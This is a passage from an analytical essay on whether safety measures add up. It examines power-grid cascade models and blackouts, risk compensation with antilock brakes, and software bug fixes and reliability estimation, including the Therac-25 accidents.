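| 200,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 million | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **All blackouts** | **111** | **61** | **61.5** |
| **All customers cut off** | **6 million** | **5 million** | **6 million** |

Halving the number of small blackouts reduces the total number of blackouts by 45% but the number of customers who lose power by only 17%. A 50% rise in the largest blackouts cancels that reduction. Operators would struggle to notice the rise, because even at the old rate there was about a one in three chance of three or more large blackouts in 20 years.

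Research on simpler networks has produced similar results. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht used a version of the sandpile in which the grains stand for load. When a point in the network reaches its limit of grains, it passes them to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. Brummitt and colleagues joined two such networks and varied the number of links between them.

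A few links between the networks reduced the largest cascades in each, because the neighbour could absorb excess load. With too many links, the largest cascades in each network became more frequent again, partly because load also arrived from the neighbour and partly because each link let the whole system hold more load. The largest cascades across the combined system also grew. A grid owner who considered only one network could therefore choose a number of links that was good for that network but worse for the two together.

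*Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) added a controller to a sandpile model to change how often a new grain started a cascade. Avoiding cascades let load build up, so the cascades that did occur could be much larger. For many ways of measuring their harm, the least harmful policy was to allow some cascades. Trying too hard to prevent them could push a network from safely below its critical point to above it.

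These sandpile models leave out most of what happens in a grid. Their load moves only between neighbours, whereas losing a real line can change flows hundreds of kilometres away. The results show that preventing small failures could lead to more large ones, but not how big this effect would be in any actual grid.

### The comparison with forest fires

People often compare this trade-off to putting out forest fires. If firefighters extinguish every small fire, dead wood and undergrowth accumulate, and later fires can become more intense. The fuel corresponds to the load that builds up in the sandpile.

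Kreider and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*, identified a second effect that occurs even without extra fuel. Fires are easier to put out in mild weather than in hot, dry and windy weather, so a larger share of the burning happens in extreme conditions and the average severity rises. Kreider and colleagues call this the "suppression bias". In their simulations, its effects over a human lifetime exceeded those of fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

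The two effects have different implications for the cumulativeness thesis because the suppression bias can raise average severity while total harm falls, whereas fuel accumulation can make severe cases more common or worse. To tell which is happening in a grid, analysts have to count large blackouts per year, because their share of all blackouts would rise either way.

The comparison with forest fires is also imperfect because mild fires can benefit a forest, while a small blackout has little value except as a warning. Engineers can get the same warning from overloads that operators relieve before customers lose power. If operators recorded every such overload and engineers then strengthened those lines, the simulated grid would get its upgrades without the small blackouts.

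### Designs that fit the expected shock

Carlson and Doyle (1999) argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that heavy-tailed, power-law losses can result from careful design, without the system drifting to a critical point. Designers with limited resources protect most heavily against the shocks they consider most likely. The resulting system withstands those shocks well but is vulnerable to rare or unforeseen ones and to design mistakes.

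Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forester can build four kilometres of firebreak. Nine out of ten fires start in the west and the rest in the east, and each fire burns 1,000 hectares divided by the kilometres of firebreak on its side. The average area burned is smallest with three kilometres in the west and one in the east. Western fires then burn 333 hectares and eastern fires burn 1,000, for an average of 400. An even split would give an average of 500.

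The eastern fires happen one-ninth as often and are three times as large. If the forester divides the firebreak among many areas by the same rule, fire sizes follow a power law in which fires three times as large always happen one-ninth as often.

If the forester had the odds backwards and nine out of ten fires start in the east, the optimised design loses an average of 933 hectares per fire, while the even split still loses 500. The forester reduced the listed risk by taking protection away from a risk that turned out to be larger. If the extra firebreak in the west had been added without taking any from the east, it would have reduced losses under either set of odds. Highly optimised tolerance is therefore mainly a warning about moving protection from one danger to another, or building a system so close to its limits that it depends on the forecast being right.

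### Do real grids sit near a critical point?

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole analysed the 427 North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). The blackout sizes had a heavy-tailed distribution, and the record resembled the output of a sandpile model. *Validating OPA with WECC Data* (2013) tested the group's simulation against the grid of western North America, and the simulation reproduced the recorded distribution of blackout sizes fairly well.

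Other researchers agree that large blackouts are surprisingly common but are less sure of the exact distribution. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) examined the number of customers affected by American blackouts. A power law with a tail exponent of about 1.3 fitted the largest blackouts well, but the paper could not rule out a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster. An exponent of 1.3 implies that the average is finite, unlike in the nuclear loss data, but large blackouts still account for much of the total number of customers affected.

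A heavy tail is weak evidence for self-organised criticality because other mechanisms, such as highly optimised tolerance, also produce one. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) traced the tail to the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a cascade that cuts off one of them causes a very large blackout. They supported this explanation with simulations of the German transmission grid. If they are right, preventing small blackouts need not make large ones more frequent.

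The timing of blackouts also weakens the sandpile comparison. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen analysed 19 years of North American data and found that blackouts varied with the season and had more long gaps between them than a simple sandpile would produce. They concluded that the sandpile is a questionable model of blackouts. OPA is more realistic than a sandpile, so this criticism does not settle whether OPA's results on prevention are wrong.

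Critics can also object that the model's engineers strengthen lines only after trouble occurs, while real planners forecast demand and build ahead of it. If regulators require a margin of spare capacity that grows with demand, the grid does not drift to its limit, and relieving small overloads does not use up the margin. Demand may also stop growing, as it nearly did in the United States for more than a decade after 2007. One reply is that spare capacity is expensive and owners are tempted to use it to trade more electricity. Whether the mechanism works in a particular grid therefore depends on whether someone enforces the margin.

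Prevention does not always backfire, even in the OPA model. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) extended the model to include short-term changes in demand and devices that adjust their consumption to help balance the grid. This control reduced the number of blackouts without making large ones more likely.

The historical record gives the thesis little support. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite decades of engineering improvements. The improvements may have been too small, or growing use of the grid and deregulated electricity trading may have offset them. The trend alone cannot show whether preventing small blackouts was the cause.

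### The relays in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 55 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It began near Cleveland, Ohio, where several high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. The first lines to fail were carrying less than their rated load. Their power moved to other lines, which overloaded, and at 4:06 p.m. the loss of the major Sammis–Star line started a rapid cascade of failures.

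Relays did much to spread the blackout. Many of the lines that tripped in the next five minutes had impedance relays, which respond to the ratio of voltage to current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio normally means a fault. But a heavily loaded line in a weakened grid can also have a low ratio. Layton explains in an engineering course on the blackout that these relays were responding to overloads, not faults. Backup relays were the most prone to this, because they also covered faults beyond the far end of their own line in case the relays there failed.

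Without these trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One Ohio line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rated load for 20 minutes before it failed. That delay might have given operators time to recognise the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio, which could have saved the rest of the grid. Instead, most of the cascade took less than three minutes.

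The backup relays reduced the known risk that a fault would persist and damage equipment, but they made it easier for overloads to spread. Engineers could reduce this added risk without removing the protection. Later North American rules generally require relay settings that keep a line in service at up to 150% of its highest seasonal rating.

The spread of the 2003 blackout fits the cascade models well, since each lost line increased the load on others. Its origin fits the theory of self-organised criticality less well, because the first lines failed before reaching their limits. Untrimmed trees, faulty alarm software and poor awareness in the control room caused the early failures. Trimming the trees would have reduced the risk of both large and small blackouts.

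### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the collapse as the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose.

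Voltage depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply more reactive power than they absorb.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, which included reducing exports and reconnecting lines. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), this damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because it reduced the load on the lines. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, calls the procedure relatively ineffective at damping. Either way, a measure against oscillations had increased the danger of overvoltage, although the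 voltage was still within the permitted range.

Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that the cut removed about 100 megavars of absorption (the megavar is the unit of reactive power). The voltage rose, and relays began to disconnect generators:

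| Time | Where generators disconnected | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Five areas, including Segovia and Seville | 928 megawatts |

The plants lost at Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining generators and caused more of them to disconnect. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

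Some protections left the grid more exposed. Overvoltage relays protect equipment, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants had set them below the required thresholds or without a delay that would let a brief spike pass. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because they had disconnected some when the earlier oscillations lowered the voltage.

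The grid's last defence was an automatic system that disconnects customers when generation falls short. It worked as planned, but its designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency, not rising voltage. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the events that raised the voltage further. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also concluded that the defence system could not isolate an incident of this kind.

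This blackout resembles what Carlson and Doyle describe, because protections built for an expected emergency did not work in an unexpected one. It also fits the broader idea of a cascade in which each failure makes the next more likely. It does not fit the OPA account, in which growing demand pushes lines towards overload. The trouble in Spain came partly from lines that carried too little power. OPA's flow calculation ignores voltage and reactive power, so a planner who used such a model to search for dangers would have missed this one.

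Before the blackout, the Spanish operator had identified the weakness in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). The panel's simulations indicate that an extra margin of capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also indicate that much more inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

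## Antilock brakes: how drivers respond to safer cars

In the reactor and grid cases, added protections caused problems mainly by interfering with equipment or with each other. A safety measure can also lose its benefit because people take more risks once they have it. Antilock brakes became the best-known test of this behavioural adaptation because engineers had good reason to expect fewer crashes, but crashes did not fall as much as they expected.

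### What the test tracks promised

In an emergency, most drivers brake either too gently or so hard that the wheels lock. Locked front wheels make the car slide straight ahead however the driver steers, and locked rear wheels can make it spin. An antilock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal and can still steer.

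Between 1988 and 1991 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, tested 14 vehicles with antilock brakes on all four wheels. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarises the results. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with the system on, no vehicle swung out of line. With the system off, vehicles swung out of line on every surface, including in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. Antilock brakes typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on ordinary wet pavement. They lengthened stops on gravel by 28%, because they keep the wheels from locking, and locked wheels pile up loose stones that help slow the car.

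German forecasts suggested that fitting antilock brakes to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. But the drivers in track tests were experts who knew they were about to brake hard.

### The Munich taxis

For *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose the safer cabs. They collected accident records for 1981–1983 and studied driving behavior in 1985–1986.

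Gerald Wilde, the psychologist whose theory the experiment tested, reports in his book *Target Risk* that the company's cabs had 747 accidents over the three years. Cabs with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, but the difference could easily have been chance. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and more that were not. Accidents were equally severe in both groups.

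Observers later rode on 113 trips over an 18-kilometre route. They did not know which brakes each cab had, and the drivers did not know anyone was rating them. Drivers with antilock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and merged less smoothly. They also created more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They drove faster at one of the four points where the researchers measured speed.

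Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

The differences in driving style are good evidence that drivers adapted, but the accident count is weaker evidence that adaptation cancelled the whole benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone could have shifted the comparison by about 14% in either direction, so a real reduction of 5% or 10% could have gone unnoticed. Taxi drivers may also adapt more than other people, because they earn more by driving faster and use their brakes all day.

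### Peltzman and Wilde

In the 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without these rules, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, attributed this to drivers taking more risks. Driving fast saves time but makes a crash more likely. If a safety device makes crashes less harmful to drivers, they have less reason to slow down, so they drive faster. Pedestrians are exposed to the faster cars without the added protection. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, notes that Peltzman believed extra deaths outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it. Other researchers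 had found that belts and the federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. Peltzman's result also depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules, and a modest error in that forecast could hide a benefit.

Peltzman's argument holds even if the offset is only partial. Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. In his theory, people have a target level of risk, and when driving feels safer than that, they take more chances until the risk returns to the target. A safety device would therefore have no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it changed how much risk people are willing to accept.

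The Munich taxi company then made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records, and accidents fell sharply. Wilde took this as support for his theory, but Peltzman's argument predicts the same result, because accidents had become more expensive for the drivers.

Road deaths in the United States fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1966 to about 12 in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Wilde's supporters can reply that the target fell, but unless they can measure it separately, no accident record could prove them wrong.

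### How much adaptation cancels a gain

Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and a new device would prevent 20% of those deaths if nobody drove differently. The table shows what happens if drivers respond by taking more risks:

| Offset | Increase in risk from driving style | Deaths a year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 800 | −20% |
| Partial | 10% | 880 | −12% |
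| Full | 25% | 1,000 | 0% |
| Excess | 40% | 1,120 | +12% |

If a device cuts deaths by 20%, from 1,000 to 800, riskier driving must raise the remaining 800 by 25% to cancel the gain. In general, if a device cuts risk by a fraction g, drivers must raise the remaining risk by g/(1 − g) to cancel the gain. A device that prevents half of all deaths therefore keeps some benefit unless drivers at least double the remaining risk.

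By a common rule of thumb, fatal crashes increase with roughly the fourth power of average speed. Driving about 6% faster would therefore cancel the 20% gain, and driving about 19% faster would cancel a 50% gain.

### Antilock brakes in American crash records

Kahane and Dang examined American crashes from 1995 to 2007. They did not know how far people drove cars with each type of brake, so they compared crashes that brakes might affect with a control group of crashes that brakes could hardly affect, such as those in which a car was hit while standing still or struck from behind.

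An earlier NHTSA analysis shows how the method works. It used collisions between vehicles on dry roads as the control group. Cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes had 431 fatal crashes in which they ran off the road or overturned, and 1,021 control crashes, a ratio of 0.422. Cars from the first two model years with the brakes had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540, which is 28% higher.

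The later study had far more data and adjusted for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time. It estimated these effects for antilock brakes on all four wheels:

| Type of crash | Cars | Light trucks and vans |
|---|---|---|
| **Fatal crashes** | | |
| All | −1% | +1% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +6% |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +10% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | −14% |
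| **All crashes, mostly non-fatal** | | |
| All | −6% | −8% |
| Running off the road | +1% | −11% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −17% | −20% |
| The same on a wet, snowy or icy road | −37% | −36% |

The total changes in fatal crashes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, as are the increases in running off the road for light trucks. The 9% and 34% increases for cars are statistically significant. Antilock brakes therefore prevented many crashes but few deaths, if any, because additional deaths from running off the road roughly offset the reduction in deaths from other crashes. Kahane and Dang still judged that the reductions in damage and minor injuries were worth at least roughly what the brakes cost.

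### Did drivers cause the extra crashes?

Behavioural adaptation is one possible explanation for the cars that ran off the road, and some track experiments support it. Smiley and Rochford tested 80 drivers on a closed course. Those who had practised hard braking with antilock brakes drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes, but those who had only been told about the benefits did not drive significantly faster.

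NHTSA looked for the same effect on public roads. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured speeds from overpasses at four sites on Ohio highways and used licence plates to identify each car's brakes. Cars with antilock brakes were faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The team took its measurements on divided highways in daylight, so the results provide little evidence about speeds on bends or snow.

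In a telephone survey for the same research programme, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had antilock brakes. Mazzae and colleagues asked how people could adapt to something many of them knew so little about. In another experiment, researchers suddenly moved a styrofoam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry pavement, 69% did not brake hard enough to activate antilock brakes or lock ordinary ones.

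Misuse could explain part of the problem. Some drivers released the pedal when it vibrated, or pumped it as they would have with older brakes. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% in the early 1990s to 9% in the later data, after NHTSA and the car industry taught the public to keep pressing. TRL, a British transport laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men with antilock brakes, even when they understood the system. It suggested younger men might do better because they can press the pedal harder.

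Antilock brakes may also have made panicked steering more dangerous. A car with locked front wheels doesn't turn when the driver jerks the steering wheel, but a car with antilock brakes does, and may leave the road. NHTSA's simulator and track tests found drivers steering too sharply, but few of them left the road. Kahane and Dang suggest that even moderate steering can start a skid on a wet road, where braking has already used up most of the tyres' grip. They concluded that nobody had convincingly explained the increase. The American results therefore show that a safety device can fail to save lives, but not that behavioural adaptation was the reason.

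### Measures that kept their benefit

Seat belts allow a cleaner test of Peltzman's argument. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths should rise among pedestrians and others whom the belts do not protect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use and deaths from every American state. It found that belt use reduced total deaths, and it found no significant evidence of compensating behaviour.

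The reduction was considerably smaller than NHTSA had estimated. Adaptation too slight to detect could explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise because the people most likely to crash are the least likely to obey a belt law.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimate that belt laws reduced occupant deaths by 4% to 6%, and added 22 years of data. With the longer record, they found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5% to 9% reduction.

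Electronic stability control is even stronger evidence that drivers don't fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation compared vehicles that had stability control and antilock brakes with the same models that had only antilock brakes. Stability control reduced fatal crashes by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks. It reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks. These are early estimates, but they come from ordinary driving, so they include the effect of any extra risks drivers took in the equipped vehicles.

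Antilock brakes saved few lives by themselves, but stability control, which saves many, uses their hardware, including the wheel sensors and the ability to brake each wheel separately. Kahane and Dang calculate the combined effect of the two systems on fatal run-off-road crashes in cars as 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, a 30% reduction.

The newest large studies concern automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Its *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) reports a 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes for vehicles with the system. The reduction reached 52% in newer models, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). For the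 version that detects pedestrians, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports only a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles.

The 49% figure covers only rear-end crashes, the kind the system targets. Antilock brakes also looked excellent on their target crashes, with 37% fewer at-fault collisions on slippery roads. But about three in ten American crashes are rear-end collisions, so halving them removes about 15% of all crashes. Other crashes would have to rise by about 21% to cancel that reduction.

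### What makes a benefit disappear

Drivers can respond only to a change they notice. This may be why people who had practised hard braking on the track drove faster, while ordinary owners in Ohio showed no clear difference. Drivers usually don't notice stability control and emergency braking until a moment of danger, so they get little practice at relying on them.

Noticing a safety device is not enough to change how people drive, though. People know when they are wearing a seat belt, but a belt doesn't help them corner faster or stop later, and a crash is still unpleasant and expensive. Antilock brakes, by contrast, give drivers control that they can use to save time. Drivers are therefore more likely to adapt to measures that improve a car's handling than to measures that work only in an emergency, although this explanation is based on a handful of devices and researchers have not tested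 it directly.

Whether riskier driving cancels a safety benefit also depends on the size of the benefit. NHTSA estimates that a seat belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, so a driver would have to raise the remaining risk by about 80% to cancel that benefit. An increase of about 6% would cancel the 6% reduction in car crashes from antilock brakes.

For these reasons, behavioural adaptation usually shrinks a safety gain without eliminating it. Adaptation is most likely to turn the gain into a loss when the real benefit is small and drivers believe it is large, or when most of the harm from drivers' extra risk-taking falls on other people. For example, a driver who expects antilock brakes to shorten every stop may follow the car ahead more closely on gravel or loose snow, where the brakes make stops longer.

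## Software: bug fixes, security patches and the faults that remain

Software ought to suit the cumulativeness thesis well. A program does not wear out, so a fault that a programmer has properly removed should stay removed. But programmers sometimes repair the wrong fault or add a new one while repairing the old, and they usually cannot tell how many faults remain. Attackers also search for security faults that ordinary users would almost never encounter.

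### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and a strong beam could kill a patient if the turntable was in the wrong position. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 machines. As Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

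An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam when something was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, apparently counting only hardware faults.

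The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and its display showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed a key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often paused. The same thing happened repeatedly until the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

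AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer, so they changed the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch and added a software check. The company then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It admitted to the FDA, the American regulator, that it could only suspect the cause.

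Two of the six overdoses came before this repair and four after it. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety. AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury. The claim of greater safety therefore made the real fault harder to find.

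In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses that killed them. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to find out why. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made this correction within about eight seconds, one part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. In January 1987, a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima.

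Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got its figure by combining the failure probability of a switch with those of other interlocks. Even if the figure was right for the switches, it did not apply to the whole machine. If the switches had accounted for a tenth of the total risk, making them 100,000 times safer would have reduced the total by only 10%.

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault that proved fatal on the machine in Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that a Therac-20 there blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and traced the problem to the unusual ways the students corrected their typing. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault only blew fuses.

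In September 1985, before the deaths in Tyler, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable. AECL agreed to add one only in 1987, along with a circuit that stops the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Repairing each software flaw as it appeared had not made the machine safe, and Leveson and Turner conclude that "there will always be another bug". An FDA official wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software problem, but that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results. Like the sprinklers Hansson recommends, these protections work without anyone knowing the cause in advance.

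### Rare faults and bad fixes

Most rare faults do much less harm than the deadly one at Tyler, and repairing them may not be worth the risk. Edward Adams of IBM examined service records for large software products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of frequent faults, which appeared early in a program's life. After that, a typical customer was better off waiting until a fault caused trouble before repairing it, partly because repairs introduced new errors.

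Later research has measured how often repairs go wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) studied post-release fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were incorrect and had affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous tasks. The Tyler fault was a concurrency bug. Programmers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

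Gu, Barr and colleagues found in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three other projects. This percentage is a share of bugs, not of fixes.

Suppose a programmer repairs 100 faults that each strike once in 5,000 years. This saves 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. If 15 of the fixes each add a fault that strikes once a century, they add 15/100, or 0.15 failures a year. The program now fails more often, even though 85 of the 100 repairs were flawless. The balance is very different for faults that strike more often:

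| How often each of the 100 faults strikes | Failures saved a year | Failures added a year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 10 | 0.15 | −9.85 |
| Once in 100 years | 1 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| Once in 5,000 years | 0.02 | 0.15 | +0.13 |

With these bad fixes, fixing the original faults reduces failures only if each fault, on average, makes a given computer fail more often than about once in 670 years. The number of computers does not change this threshold. On a million computers, the 100 rarest faults would cause 20,000 failures a year, which is well worth preventing, but the faults introduced by fixing them would cause 150,000.

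The example is pessimistic about incorrect fixes, some of which merely leave the old fault in place. If all 15 did so, the repairs would still prevent 0.017 failures a year. The example also treats all failures as equally harmful, so it doesn't justify leaving a fault like the one in Tyler unfixed. It does show that the number of bugs a team has fixed is a poor measure of how much safer the program has become.

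Programmers could reduce repeated mistakes by studying their failures as airlines do, but many do so haphazardly. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed 10 engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where software failures can have severe consequences. The engineers gathered lessons informally, lost knowledge when colleagues left, and saw some kinds of failure recur. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but such organisations should be among the most careful.

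### Scientific software and ordinary statistics

To know whether repairs have made a program safe enough, someone has to estimate how often it will still fail. Symons and Horner, in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, argue that ordinary statistics cannot characterise the errors in any but the smallest programs. They are concerned with scientific research, which increasingly depends on software too large for anyone to check completely. Their argument runs as follows:

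1. Statisticians who generalise from a sample assume that the errors in the whole population follow some probability distribution.
2. Nobody can know that a large program satisfies this assumption. It may contain a section whose errors follow no such distribution, and a finite sample may miss that section.
3. The only other known method is to test every path through the program, meaning every sequence of steps that it can take.
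4. Nobody could finish those tests. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every 10 lines can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. At one path a second, testing them all would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

Symons and Horner add that automated methods of proving programs correct run into the same explosion of paths.

Their point about paths is sound, but the second step requires more than a tester needs. A tester can estimate how often a program fails by running it on a random sample of real users' inputs and counting the failures. This works however strange the code is, because each run either fails or succeeds. If 3,000 such runs all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 1 run in 1,000. The sample may miss a faulty section of code, but probably only one that users seldom reach.

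Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, extend this reasoning to programs that run continuously. Such a program may be entirely predictable, but its failures look random from outside because its inputs are unpredictable. If the program has many faults that each cause failures rarely and independently of the others, a theorem implies that the failures approximately follow a Poisson process, arriving at random but at a steady average rate that testers can estimate from the record.

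The estimate holds only if the inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it carried navigation software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path. Ariane 5 accelerated faster sideways, so a number became too large for the software to convert. The main computer and its backup both crashed because they shared the fault.

Testers must also be able to notice every failure. In Tyler, the Therac-25's display showed the operator too small a dose when the patient had received an enormous one. Failures in scientific software are often hard to notice too, because researchers run a simulation when they don't already know the answer, so a wrong result may look as plausible as a right one. This difficulty is a stronger reason to worry about scientific software than the one Symons and Horner give.

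The program must also stay the same. Schäbe and Braband write that a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. Taken strictly, every repair would make the earlier record useless. The same problem arises when developers patch the behaviour of an AI model.

### What reliability growth can and cannot show

Models of reliability growth offer a way around this problem by treating the repairs as part of the record. Analysts note how long the program ran before each failure, assume that programmers then removed the fault, and use the trend to estimate the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates accurate in many cases, provided that analysts compare several models and check how well each has predicted the failures so far. They give an example from the testing of a command and control system:

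| Failures so far | Total running time in tests | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

The repairs accumulated, as the cumulativeness thesis predicts, but with diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less.

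Most of these models assume that every fix works, or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini warn that these assumptions are unsafe for critical software, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Testers have to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure to be confident that a repair has not made matters worse.

They calculate how much testers can learn from such a run. If the testers start with no opinion about the program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

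t₀ / (t₀ + t)

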